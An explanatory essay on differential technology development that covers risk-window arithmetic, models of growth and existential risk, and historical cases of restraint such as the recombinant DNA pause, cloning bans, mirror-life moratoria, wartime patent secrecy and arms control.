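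Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it to ask whether advanced AI should arrive before or after other powerful technologies. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's 2002 and 2019 definitions together to show that the wording changed from slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies to slowing their "development", which extends the idea from use to research. The 2019 definition also puts more weight on existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and includes technologies that protect against natural hazards.

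Other writers broadened the idea further. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes "differential intellectual progress", which also covers philosophical and scientific insights, and "differential progress", which could also cover things like the spread of democracy.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the idea more narrowly, as changing the relative timing of technologies to make use of risk-reducing interactions between them. Bostrom's definition sorts technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, whereas this one is based on how one technology affects the risk from another. Bringing forward a vaccine against an engineered virus would count, but bringing forward a better wheelchair wouldn't, because a wheelchair is beneficial but makes no other technology safer.

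The 2022 version of *Differential technology development* presents this as a principle. In a December 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues call it a "consideration", one way to generate options that people should then weigh more broadly. The more modest wording seems right, because the approach works only if people can both anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

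### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began introducing these locks in the 1960s.

A defensive technology reduces the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing that technology. For example, powerful quantum computers could break much of the encryption people use today, so cryptographers have been working on encryption that such computers can't break.

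A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals do in refrigerators.

The boundary between safety and defensive technologies is unclear. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although carmakers build them into cars. People also disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, might make its owner more willing to attack.

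A safety technology usually arrives with the danger or after it, because it is hard to design a lock for a weapon before knowing how the weapon works. By then it may do little good. Sandberg reports that the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons and was slow to adopt them, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A substitute, by contrast, can arrive before the dangerous technology, which may then never get the early lead that produces lock-in.

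Some defences have to arrive well before the danger. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the code, so quantum-resistant encryption that arrives on the same day as the computer is too late to protect those messages.

### How technologies affect one another's timing

Some technologies depend on others, so people can't develop them in any order they like. A telescope requires clear glass, and a telegraph requires electricity. Such dependencies are sometimes obvious long in advance. In 1714 the Swedish scientist Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight. Anyone who wanted early warning of aircraft could therefore have watched the progress of engines.

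A technology can also modify another, as radio did when it made the telephone mobile, or replace it, as petroleum products replaced whale oil. A computer needs switches, but they can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Withholding a component therefore delays a dependent technology only if nothing else can do the same job.

If neither of two technologies requires the other, the order in which they arrive may depend on little more than who chose to work on what. Sandberg mentions ideas that people knew about long before anyone put in the necessary money or effort, such as semaphore systems for long-distance messages.

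Bostrom describes a further complication in *Superintelligence*, which he calls technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends strongly to lead to the other, because one is a necessary step towards the other or because the other is an obvious next application. One of his examples is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Someone might want to speed this up because they believe a copied human mind would be safer than an artificial one. But the research might first teach people enough about brains to build an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's mind or values, and so hasten the kind of AI it was meant to forestall.

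Coupling can also be a reason to hurry. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should come before advanced nanotechnology. He thought it would speed up nanotechnology as a whole and so shorten the dangerous period between destructive nanobots and adequate defences. Nielsen replies that this is not at all obvious, because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders.

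### Vaccines before ocean voyages

Sandberg suggests that having vaccines before long ocean voyages might have saved a huge number of lives. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later, and he claims that having them first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. He adds in a footnote that Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and that people may have practised it several centuries earlier, under the Song dynasty.

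The Chinese evidence supports the claim that the technologies could have arrived in a different order, since discovering inoculation required neither modern science nor ocean-going ships. It is much weaker evidence that the pandemics were preventable. Inoculation meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with smallpox, usually to produce a milder case. That person could still pass on the full disease, which makes inoculation much riskier than a vaccine in a population with no immunity. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, before the earliest firm date for inoculation in China, and Edward Jenner did not test his vaccine until 1796. Protection against smallpox also would not have stopped measles and the other imported diseases that killed many people.

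Someone would also have had to deliver the vaccine. When Spain sent smallpox vaccine to its American colonies in 1803, doctors kept it alive during the crossing by passing it from one orphan boy to another. An invading army in 1519 might not have made that effort. An earlier vaccine could have saved many people, but we can't be sure it would have.

Sandberg also imagines a world that developed space rockets before discovering radioactivity. By the time this world had nuclear weapons, some people might have been living on other planets, where a nuclear war on Earth couldn't kill them. But the same rockets could have carried the weapons, so this world would have had long-range nuclear missiles almost as soon as it had the bomb.

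### The window of vulnerability

The window of vulnerability is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of adequate protection. Suppose a new weapon arrives in 2050 and a complete defence against it arrives in 2070. Between those dates, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses the weapon to cause a catastrophe.

With a constant yearly hazard h, the chance of a catastrophe during a window of T years is

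1 − exp(−hT).

For 20 years at 1% per year, this is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18.1%. It is slightly below 20% because the first catastrophe can happen only once. The table shows what happens when people change the dates.

| Change | Weapon | Defence | Window | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 2070 | 20 years | 18.1% |
| Defence ten years earlier | 2050 | 2060 | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Weapon ten years later | 2060 | 2070 | 10 years | 9.5% |
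| Both five years later | 2055 | 2075 | 20 years | 18.1% |
| Defence ten years earlier, weapon fifteen years earlier | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years | 22.1% |
| All progress at half speed from 2030 | 2070 | 2110 | 40 years | 33.0% |

Delaying both technologies by five years only moves the window between them. People alive between 2050 and 2055 are safer, but the chance that the weapon ever causes a catastrophe stays the same. Halving the speed of all progress is worse, because it lengthens the window as well as delaying it. In the row where both arrive earlier, a defence programme also helped the weapon's designers, which is an example of technology coupling.

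All this assumes that people can move one date without moving the other. Often they start work on a defence only after seeing the danger. If the defence always takes twenty years from that point, delaying the weapon by ten years also delays the defence by ten years, and the risk stays at 18.1%. Delay helps in this case only if someone starts work on the defence before the weapon exists.

The hazard may not be constant either. Suppose it starts at zero when the weapon arrives and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year as the weapon spreads. Over twenty years it averages 1% a year, so the total risk is still 18.1%. Over ten years it averages 0.5% a year and the total risk is 4.9%, so halving the window removes almost three quarters of the risk.

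The hazard might instead rise with each calendar year, perhaps because more people acquire the relevant skills whether or not anyone has built the weapon. Developing the defence ten years earlier then removes the ten most dangerous years and again leaves a 4.9% risk, while delaying the weapon by ten years removes the ten safest years and leaves a 13.9% risk. So an early defence can reduce the risk much more than a late weapon, even when both shorten the window equally.

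Few defences are complete. If this one reduces the hazard from 1% to 0.2% a year, the risk over the seventy years after the weapon arrives is 25.9% with a twenty-year window and 19.8% with a ten-year window. The earlier defence still helps, but most of the danger remains.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm from whatever people do instead of using the delayed technology. *safe stasis fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of the anti-nuclear movement. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear power led people to burn more coal.

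### Waiting and crossing

A yearly hazard is a state risk, meaning that it grows with the time people spend in some situation, such as one in which rival countries keep large nuclear arsenals on alert. A technology can also pose a transition risk (Bostrom calls it a step risk), which comes from making a single change. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but at the time it was a risk of carrying out the test at all. Postponing the test by a year would have reduced the risk only if physicists had used the year to check.

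Slowing down increases state risk, because people spend longer in each situation. It doesn't directly affect transition risk, though it may give people time to prepare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes both in a model of AI development. In the model, slower development adds state risk because developers spend more months at each level of capability, while transition risk, or step risk, depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Safety research gradually reduces both. Whether slowing down helps overall depends on the size of the hazards and how productive the safety research is.

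Suppose a society faces a 1% state risk each year, and a new technology would end this risk but has a one-off 30% chance of causing a disaster itself. If people adopt it now, they have a 70% chance of survival. If they wait ten years, they have about a 90.5% chance of surviving the wait. Waiting is worthwhile only if preparation during that time reduces the one-off risk to less than about 22.6%, since 0.905 × 0.774 gives the same 70% chance of survival as adopting now. If the one-off risk were only 5%, a ten-year wait could not improve the odds, because the wait alone carries a 9.5% risk.

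### Slowing everything at once

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing down all technology would usually make the end of civilization more likely, although many people's first reaction to dangerous technology is to want such a slowdown.

In their simplest model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the overall level of technology, A. If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, the total hazard over all time is

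∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Each level of technology adds to the total hazard its own hazard multiplied by the time spent there, and faster progress shortens that time. This is why halving the speed of progress doubled the window in the table. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, the total is finite and speeding up reduces it. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change that. Stopping progress for ever also makes a catastrophe certain, because any constant hazard above zero adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

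The simple model gives no reason to think the hazard will ever fall. A second model supplies one by adding a planner, who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Let x be the share of possible consumption that people keep. The hazard is proportional to

A^α x^β,

where β is greater than α, and both are positive. Take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose technology doubles. If people keep everything, the hazard doubles. If they hold their consumption where it was and spend all the gains on safety, x halves, and the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × ¼ = ½. So growth makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing, but also gives them the means to make it safer.

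When people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As they get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) had found it in an earlier version of the model. Long-term survival is possible only if doubling someone's consumption more than halves what a further unit is worth to them.

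In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, which gives civilization roughly a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some inputs to make the illustration clear, so the numbers are not a forecast.

The result holds only if people speed up everything that affects the hazard by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails. Suppose the hazard at time t is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances, perhaps because institutions learn at their own pace. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is exp(−2), or 13.5%. If people speed up technology so that A grows as (1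 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

They therefore don't object to differential technology development. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes the world safer in their model partly by leading to strict regulation sooner.

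Transition risks weaken the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed one-off risk, developing it sooner changes when people face the risk but not how large it is. Going faster increases the total risk if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, for instance because researchers skip checks. It can reduce the total if one safety measure covers several experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Stopping altogether minimizes transition risks.

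In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth lets people consume more and makes them safer. Slowing down from a higher rate could still reduce risk.

How much this should worry someone who wants to stop depends partly on how far ahead they look. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stopping might be better if the hazard is low now and will be very high at its peak. With a constant hazard of 0.01% a year, a world that stops would survive for 10,000 years on average, and its risk over the first thousand years would be 9.5%. Suppose the alternative is a 50% risk this century followed by permanent safety. Stopping is then the better choice for someone who cares mostly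 about the next thousand years, but not for someone who cares equally about every year of the next million.

The assumption of a wise planner is harder to accept. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds some support for the idea that richer societies choose more safety, since the share of spending that goes to health and the amount of research on alternative energy have both risen sharply. But people who buy health care get most of the benefit themselves. A country that gives up its own consumption to prevent a global catastrophe shares the benefit with every other country, so it will tend to do too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

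Rivalry makes this worse. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of a 2019 draft, a commenter objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Greater wealth would not stop the two states in the arms-race table from building. A planner who governs the whole world never faces their problem.

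## Holding back research and civilian technologies

Most researchers need other people's money, permission or good opinion, and most companies need customers and insurance. People who can deny them any of these can slow a technology down. The table lists six ways to do this. A moratorium is a voluntary or legally required pause, usually lasting until someone has studied the danger.

| Method | Who must comply | How it leaks |
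|---|---|---|
| Funding limit | Researchers who take that funder's money | Other funders step in |
| Professional norm | People who need their colleagues' respect | Outsiders and secret programmes ignore it |
| Moratorium | Whoever agreed to it, or everyone under the law | Work moves abroad, or the pause runs out |
| Licensing | Anyone who does the licensed work in that country | Work moves abroad or underground |
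| Liability | Anyone whom victims can identify and sue | The culprit can't pay, or victims can't prove the cause |
| Secrecy | Everyone who knows the secret | Somebody else works it out |

Liability works through the fear of lawsuits, so it can hold back a safe product as easily as a dangerous one. In 1983, Merrell Dow stopped selling its morning sickness drug Bendectin. Parents were suing the company over birth defects, although studies kept finding no link between the defects and the drug. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

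### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues published a much easier way to splice genes from different species, which meant many more laboratories could make this recombinant DNA.

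In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules. The rules required more containment for riskier experiments, both physical, such as sealed cabinets, and biological, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

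Those rules did not bind companies, though many followed them voluntarily. Competition among scientists also made the rules harder to uphold. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was trying to clone the insulin gene used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. And a norm among scientists who publish their work did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly starting to use the same methods for weapons.

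The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Scientists therefore gave up very little by pausing, which helps explain why the pause held. Berg asked a small group of people to wait some months before doing work that most of them expected to do eventually. The pause is good evidence that scientists will postpone exciting research, but much weaker evidence that they would give it up.

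### American limits on embryo research

A funder can stop only the work it pays for. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey–Wicker amendment, which bars the federal health department from funding research in which scientists create, destroy or harm human embryos. It did not make the research illegal. Two years later James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin used money from a company called Geron to isolate the first human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body.

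In 2001, as Sandberg recounts, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on 61 existing lines of embryonic stem cells, each grown from one embryo, but not on new lines. Many of the 61 turned out to be unavailable. Private donors paid for new lines, and US states offered money to keep researchers from moving abroad, including $3 billion that California's voters approved in 2004. Some laboratories had to buy two sets of equipment because they couldn't use federally funded microscopes to study ineligible lines.

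The limits slowed the work for a while. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that after 2001, American research on these cells ran 35 to 40% below the level they would otherwise have expected. Most of the shortfall came before 2004. Scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad led the recovery, presumably because they found it easiest to replace federal money.

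Britain, by contrast, has since 1990 required a licence for all research on human embryos, whoever pays for it, and nobody may keep an embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days. British law permits experiments that the US government refuses to fund, but it also covers private laboratories, which the American limit does not. A government that wants to control how people do something, and not just avoid paying for it, needs a rule like Britain's.

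### Cloning and heritable genome editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments soon banned human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Britain made it a crime in 2001. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. No US federal law bans it outright, but some states do, and federal regulators say anyone who wants to try would need their permission.

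As of 2026 nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child. Sandberg thinks the restriction on human cloning has succeeded simply because very few people want the technology. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept odds like that. People have held back the cloning of humans, but the technique has continued to develop, and companies legally clone dogs for about $50,000 each.

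Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that can be passed on to later generations. More people want this, since it might spare a family from a genetic disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost at once. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

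He Jiankui's case shows that one person with a modest laboratory can break a professional norm. His colleagues could punish him only afterwards, but the punishment may have discouraged imitators, because nobody has confirmed another such birth since. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has used its yearly spending laws since 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications to do so.

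The restriction on editing looks less secure in 2026 than the one on cloning. In May 2025 three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. That year the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could edit embryos safely. Research on embryos that are never implanted is legal in many places, so a company can do most of the work before it reaches implantation, which the law forbids.

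### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024 prominent scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that it would be handicapped by being able to feed on fewer of the nutrients around it, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*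 notes that someone could engineer it to digest more of them.

Several members of the group had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, until their own analysis changed their minds. They thought the first one was at least a decade away and would require large investments. The people best placed to build mirror organisms thus gave up that goal before anyone had a product to protect. This is unusual, because people normally learn about a technology's harms only after companies and careers depend on it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

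Funders and governments have started to follow. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In July 2026 the US government published a policy that ends federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research on biological agents. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes with approval that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

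Like Dickey–Wicker, this policy limits funding, but it reaches further. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that universities that take federal money for life sciences must also monitor some research funded by others. Those that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. A company that takes no federal money can still do the restricted research. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) says that controls on private research would need a new law from Congress, and that no government has yet passed a law against mirror life.

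The same policy also shows how a broad rule can hold back useful research. Officials had paused 40 projects in 2025 as possibly dangerous, and Huxiu reports that the projects will stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, worries that the wording is vague enough to make the policy too loose or too strict in practice.

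Scientists agree much less about the steps that lead up to a mirror organism. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a copy of the machine that cells use to make proteins, could produce such drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large part of a mirror cell. In 2025 the biochemist Ting Zhu asked in *Nature* whether scientists should stop mirror-image molecular biology, and *Mirror Life* (2025) describes meetings where they have tried to agree on where research should stop. Stopping just before the final step would leave that step easy to take, while stopping earlier would mean giving up medicines to prevent something that might never happen.

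*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from the American research institute RAND, argues that governments can't rely on secrecy to stop mirror life from being created, because the materials and skills are spread around the world. It recommends that the United States work openly with China instead, since a mirror organism from any laboratory would threaten everyone.

### Secret patents

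Governments have kept other inventions secret on a large scale. During the Second World War the US patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders on patent applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. An order put the application on hold and forbade the applicant to disclose the invention. The applicant could not appeal, and anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison.

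Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how this affected later invention. Officials had chosen important inventions, which later received more than one and a half times as many citations as similar patents, so a simple comparison would have hidden any damage. Gross instead relied on the government cancelling nearly all the secrecy orders on one day, 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and checked whether those kept secret for longer did worse.

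Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for how other patents from those years fared. Contractors could ask permission to disclose their inventions, especially to military suppliers, and their patents showed no such effect. For the other firms, the difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years later. This suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up work by a few years, and that inventors then returned to the ideas.

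Firms also changed what they worked on. Those with a high share of secret patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and this effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small firms. These firms may have kept inventing in the field and only stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks large firms would have reacted more strongly if that were the explanation.

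To test whether the inventions stayed secret, he took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and counted how often other patents and books used them. Words from secret patents became much more common as soon as the orders ended. Words from patents that officials had examined but not made secret showed no such jump in books. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, which also suggests that the inventions stayed secret. The army and other agencies were keeping secrets by other means too, so the patent orders were only part of the reason.

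This is fairly encouraging for someone who wants to delay a dangerous technology, but secrecy also delays anyone who might have used the same knowledge for protection. Secrecy orders are now rare in the United States. The patent office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications, compared with one in 25 during the war.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

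The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people resisted a technology worth a lot of money. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them.

The first is a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. A country that got 1% of the smallest benefit would gain $10 billion a year, enough to pay for the whole programme. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments that would show whether it is safe, and they cite the resulting lack of evidence as a reason not to proceed. The taboo on the subject has weakened since 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had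 grown more than twentyfold.

Each doubling of nuclear power capacity used to cut the cost of a plant by a steady percentage. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply, which in turn made new plants harder to justify. AI Impacts says safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It also notes that one country's norms may not spread to its neighbors, since France went on building reactors while Italy banned them.

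In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that using them earlier would have saved between 100,000 and a million lives. The group thinks ethics boards held the trials back because board members are blamed if a trial they approve goes wrong, but not if people die because they refused one.

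If these estimates are even roughly right, people can hold back a technology despite very large incentives to develop it. Holding back can also be a mistake, and AI Impacts plainly thinks that it sometimes was in these cases. The group's main doubt is about who would have received the money. A vaccine maker would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing a month earlier, because most of the benefit would have gone to patients. So the incentive the company resisted was much smaller than the value to society.

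Maas has compiled a broader list of about 160 candidate cases. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts some of them by why people held back, and danger is only one of many reasons. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. French officials with conflicting interests ended work on a train that ran on a cushion of air. These cases are evidence that a technology's path can depend on fairly small things, but nobody in them was trying to prevent harm, so they don't show that people can hold a technology back on purpose.

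### When bans fail

Sandberg also lists attempts that failed. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. American politicians tried to outlaw the gramophone and the video recorder. Record and film companies have fought file sharing in court for years without getting rid of it, although cheap streaming has made it less attractive. American export controls on encryption collapsed in the 1990s. Recreational drugs have probably attracted more legal attention than any other technology, but people still make and use them almost everywhere.

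These efforts failed in different ways. The bills against gramophones and video recorders never became law, so we can't learn from them whether a ban would have worked. Canada's ban on margarine lasted more than sixty years, which many campaigners would count as a success. Drug laws stopped much of the scientific research on drugs but not their use. Sandberg concludes from this that research is generally easier to suppress than use. Scientists mostly work in the open and need grants and reputations, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law.

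He suggests that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure (or its use is obvious), when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. He doesn't say whether a ban needs all three. He drew these conditions from his own examples, so they are likely to fit those examples. The first four cases in the table are a better test because they are not on his list.

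| Case | Large or visible equipment | Few people want it | One point of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No | No | The pause held for seven months |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Yes, within a country | Some countries stopped building |
| Covid challenge trials | No | No | Nearly | None until vaccines had approval |
| Geoengineering experiments | Partly | Yes, so far | No | Very few took place |
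| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | No confirmed births |
| US embryo research | No | No | Only for federal money | Slowed, then recovered |
| Encryption exports | No | No | No | Controls collapsed |
| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | Widespread use |

A ban doesn't need all three conditions to hold, because several of these bans held and none of the cases meets all three. The evidence fits a looser reading much better, that any one condition helps a lot. Every case that fully meets at least one condition saw some lasting restraint, and encryption and drugs meet none.

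The recombinant DNA pause is the exception, since it held without any of the other three conditions. It probably helped that the pause was short and that everyone who could do the experiments belonged to the same profession and cared what the others thought. Such a close professional community could be a fourth condition for research, though it tends to disappear as a technique becomes easier and outsiders start using it. Mirror life research meets this condition today, and few people want to create mirror life. Both could change within a decade or two if mirror molecules become a profitable industry.

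Sandberg adds that none of the bans was watertight. That matters most when a single evasion could be catastrophic, as with Bostrom's self-copying robots. A ban on mirror bacteria that stopped 99 laboratories out of 100 might only delay a catastrophe.

### Were these technologies worth building?

Many supposed cases of restraint may involve technologies that nobody had a good reason to build. Maas says that electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But early batteries were heavy and ran down quickly, which would have been enough to put most drivers off. People who cancel a project that is both dangerous and a waste of money may prefer to talk about the danger.

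A list of technologies that people dropped while talking about risk can be misleading. Suppose people consider 1,000 risky technologies, of which 900 would lose money and 100 would be profitable. They drop all 900 unprofitable ones, and in 100 of those cases somebody also mentions the risk. They build 90 of the profitable ones and give up the other ten because of the risk. A historian who collects the cases where people dropped a technology and talked about risk will find 110, but risk was the reason in only ten. The list will also leave out the 90 technologies that people built, so the historian can't work out from it that people gave up one in ten of the profitable technologies because of the risk.

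The real lists have this problem. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming and asking around, then chose promising ones to study (*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*). That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how common restraint is.

Maas replies that the bias also runs the other way. People remember the weapons that countries built, while a proposal that someone quietly dropped ends up in a footnote or leaves no record. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when those who abandoned it thought it could. Both points are reasonable. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so we can't conclude much from the number 160.

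A better way to check whether restraint was real in a single case is to see what happens when it weakens. If people rush in, they wanted the technology all along. Genetic engineering became an industry soon after Asilomar, papers on geoengineering multiplied once the taboo broke, and private money for embryo research appeared as soon as federal money was off limits, so the restraint was real in all three cases. Human cloning has never had such a test, and perhaps hardly anyone would pursue it if it became legal.

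To find out how common restraint is, a historian would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. In 1967, for example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they expected by the end of the century. For each one that never arrived, the historian could ask whether it was impossible, unprofitable or unwanted, or whether somebody stopped it. Kahn and Wiener will have missed some technologies, but they could not have chosen their examples based on the outcomes.

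## Limiting weapons

Funders, regulators and courts can restrain laboratories in their own country, but they have no power over a foreign army. Rival states have still limited quite a few weapons.

States find it easier to limit a weapon that isn't much use. Poison gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead, and achieved little against troops with good masks. Generals lost less by giving up gas than they would have by giving up artillery.

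Fear of retaliation can also hold rivals back. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to respond in kind. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used gas in China, both against armies that couldn't retaliate.

Rivals also worry about cheating. They can fairly safely agree to limit large weapons that are slow to build, such as battleships, because they would notice a new one years before it was ready for use. If a weapon is easy to hide, they may need inspectors. Catching a cheat helps only if somebody imposes a large enough penalty. In the two-state arms race, a penalty that was too small changed nothing.

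### When inspectors see too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse arms inspections because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see how to win a war. Someone who searches a base for forbidden missiles also learns how many permitted missiles it has and how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, an honest state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, so they find fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation for the failure of arms control, though it is a common one.

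In their model, one state could arm in secret, while its rival watches and offers it better terms in their disputes for as long as it doesn't. If we ignore the fact that people value later gains less, secret arming doesn't pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that fails. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for restraint, drawn from what both sides save by avoiding an arms race. G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. If the attempt succeeds, the cheat always loses the reward, because everyone then sees the weapon.

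With the invented values S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, the right side is 5 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the rival must be able to detect at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If the cheat can build the weapon faster, so that λ is 0.3, the rival must be able to detect at least about 71%.

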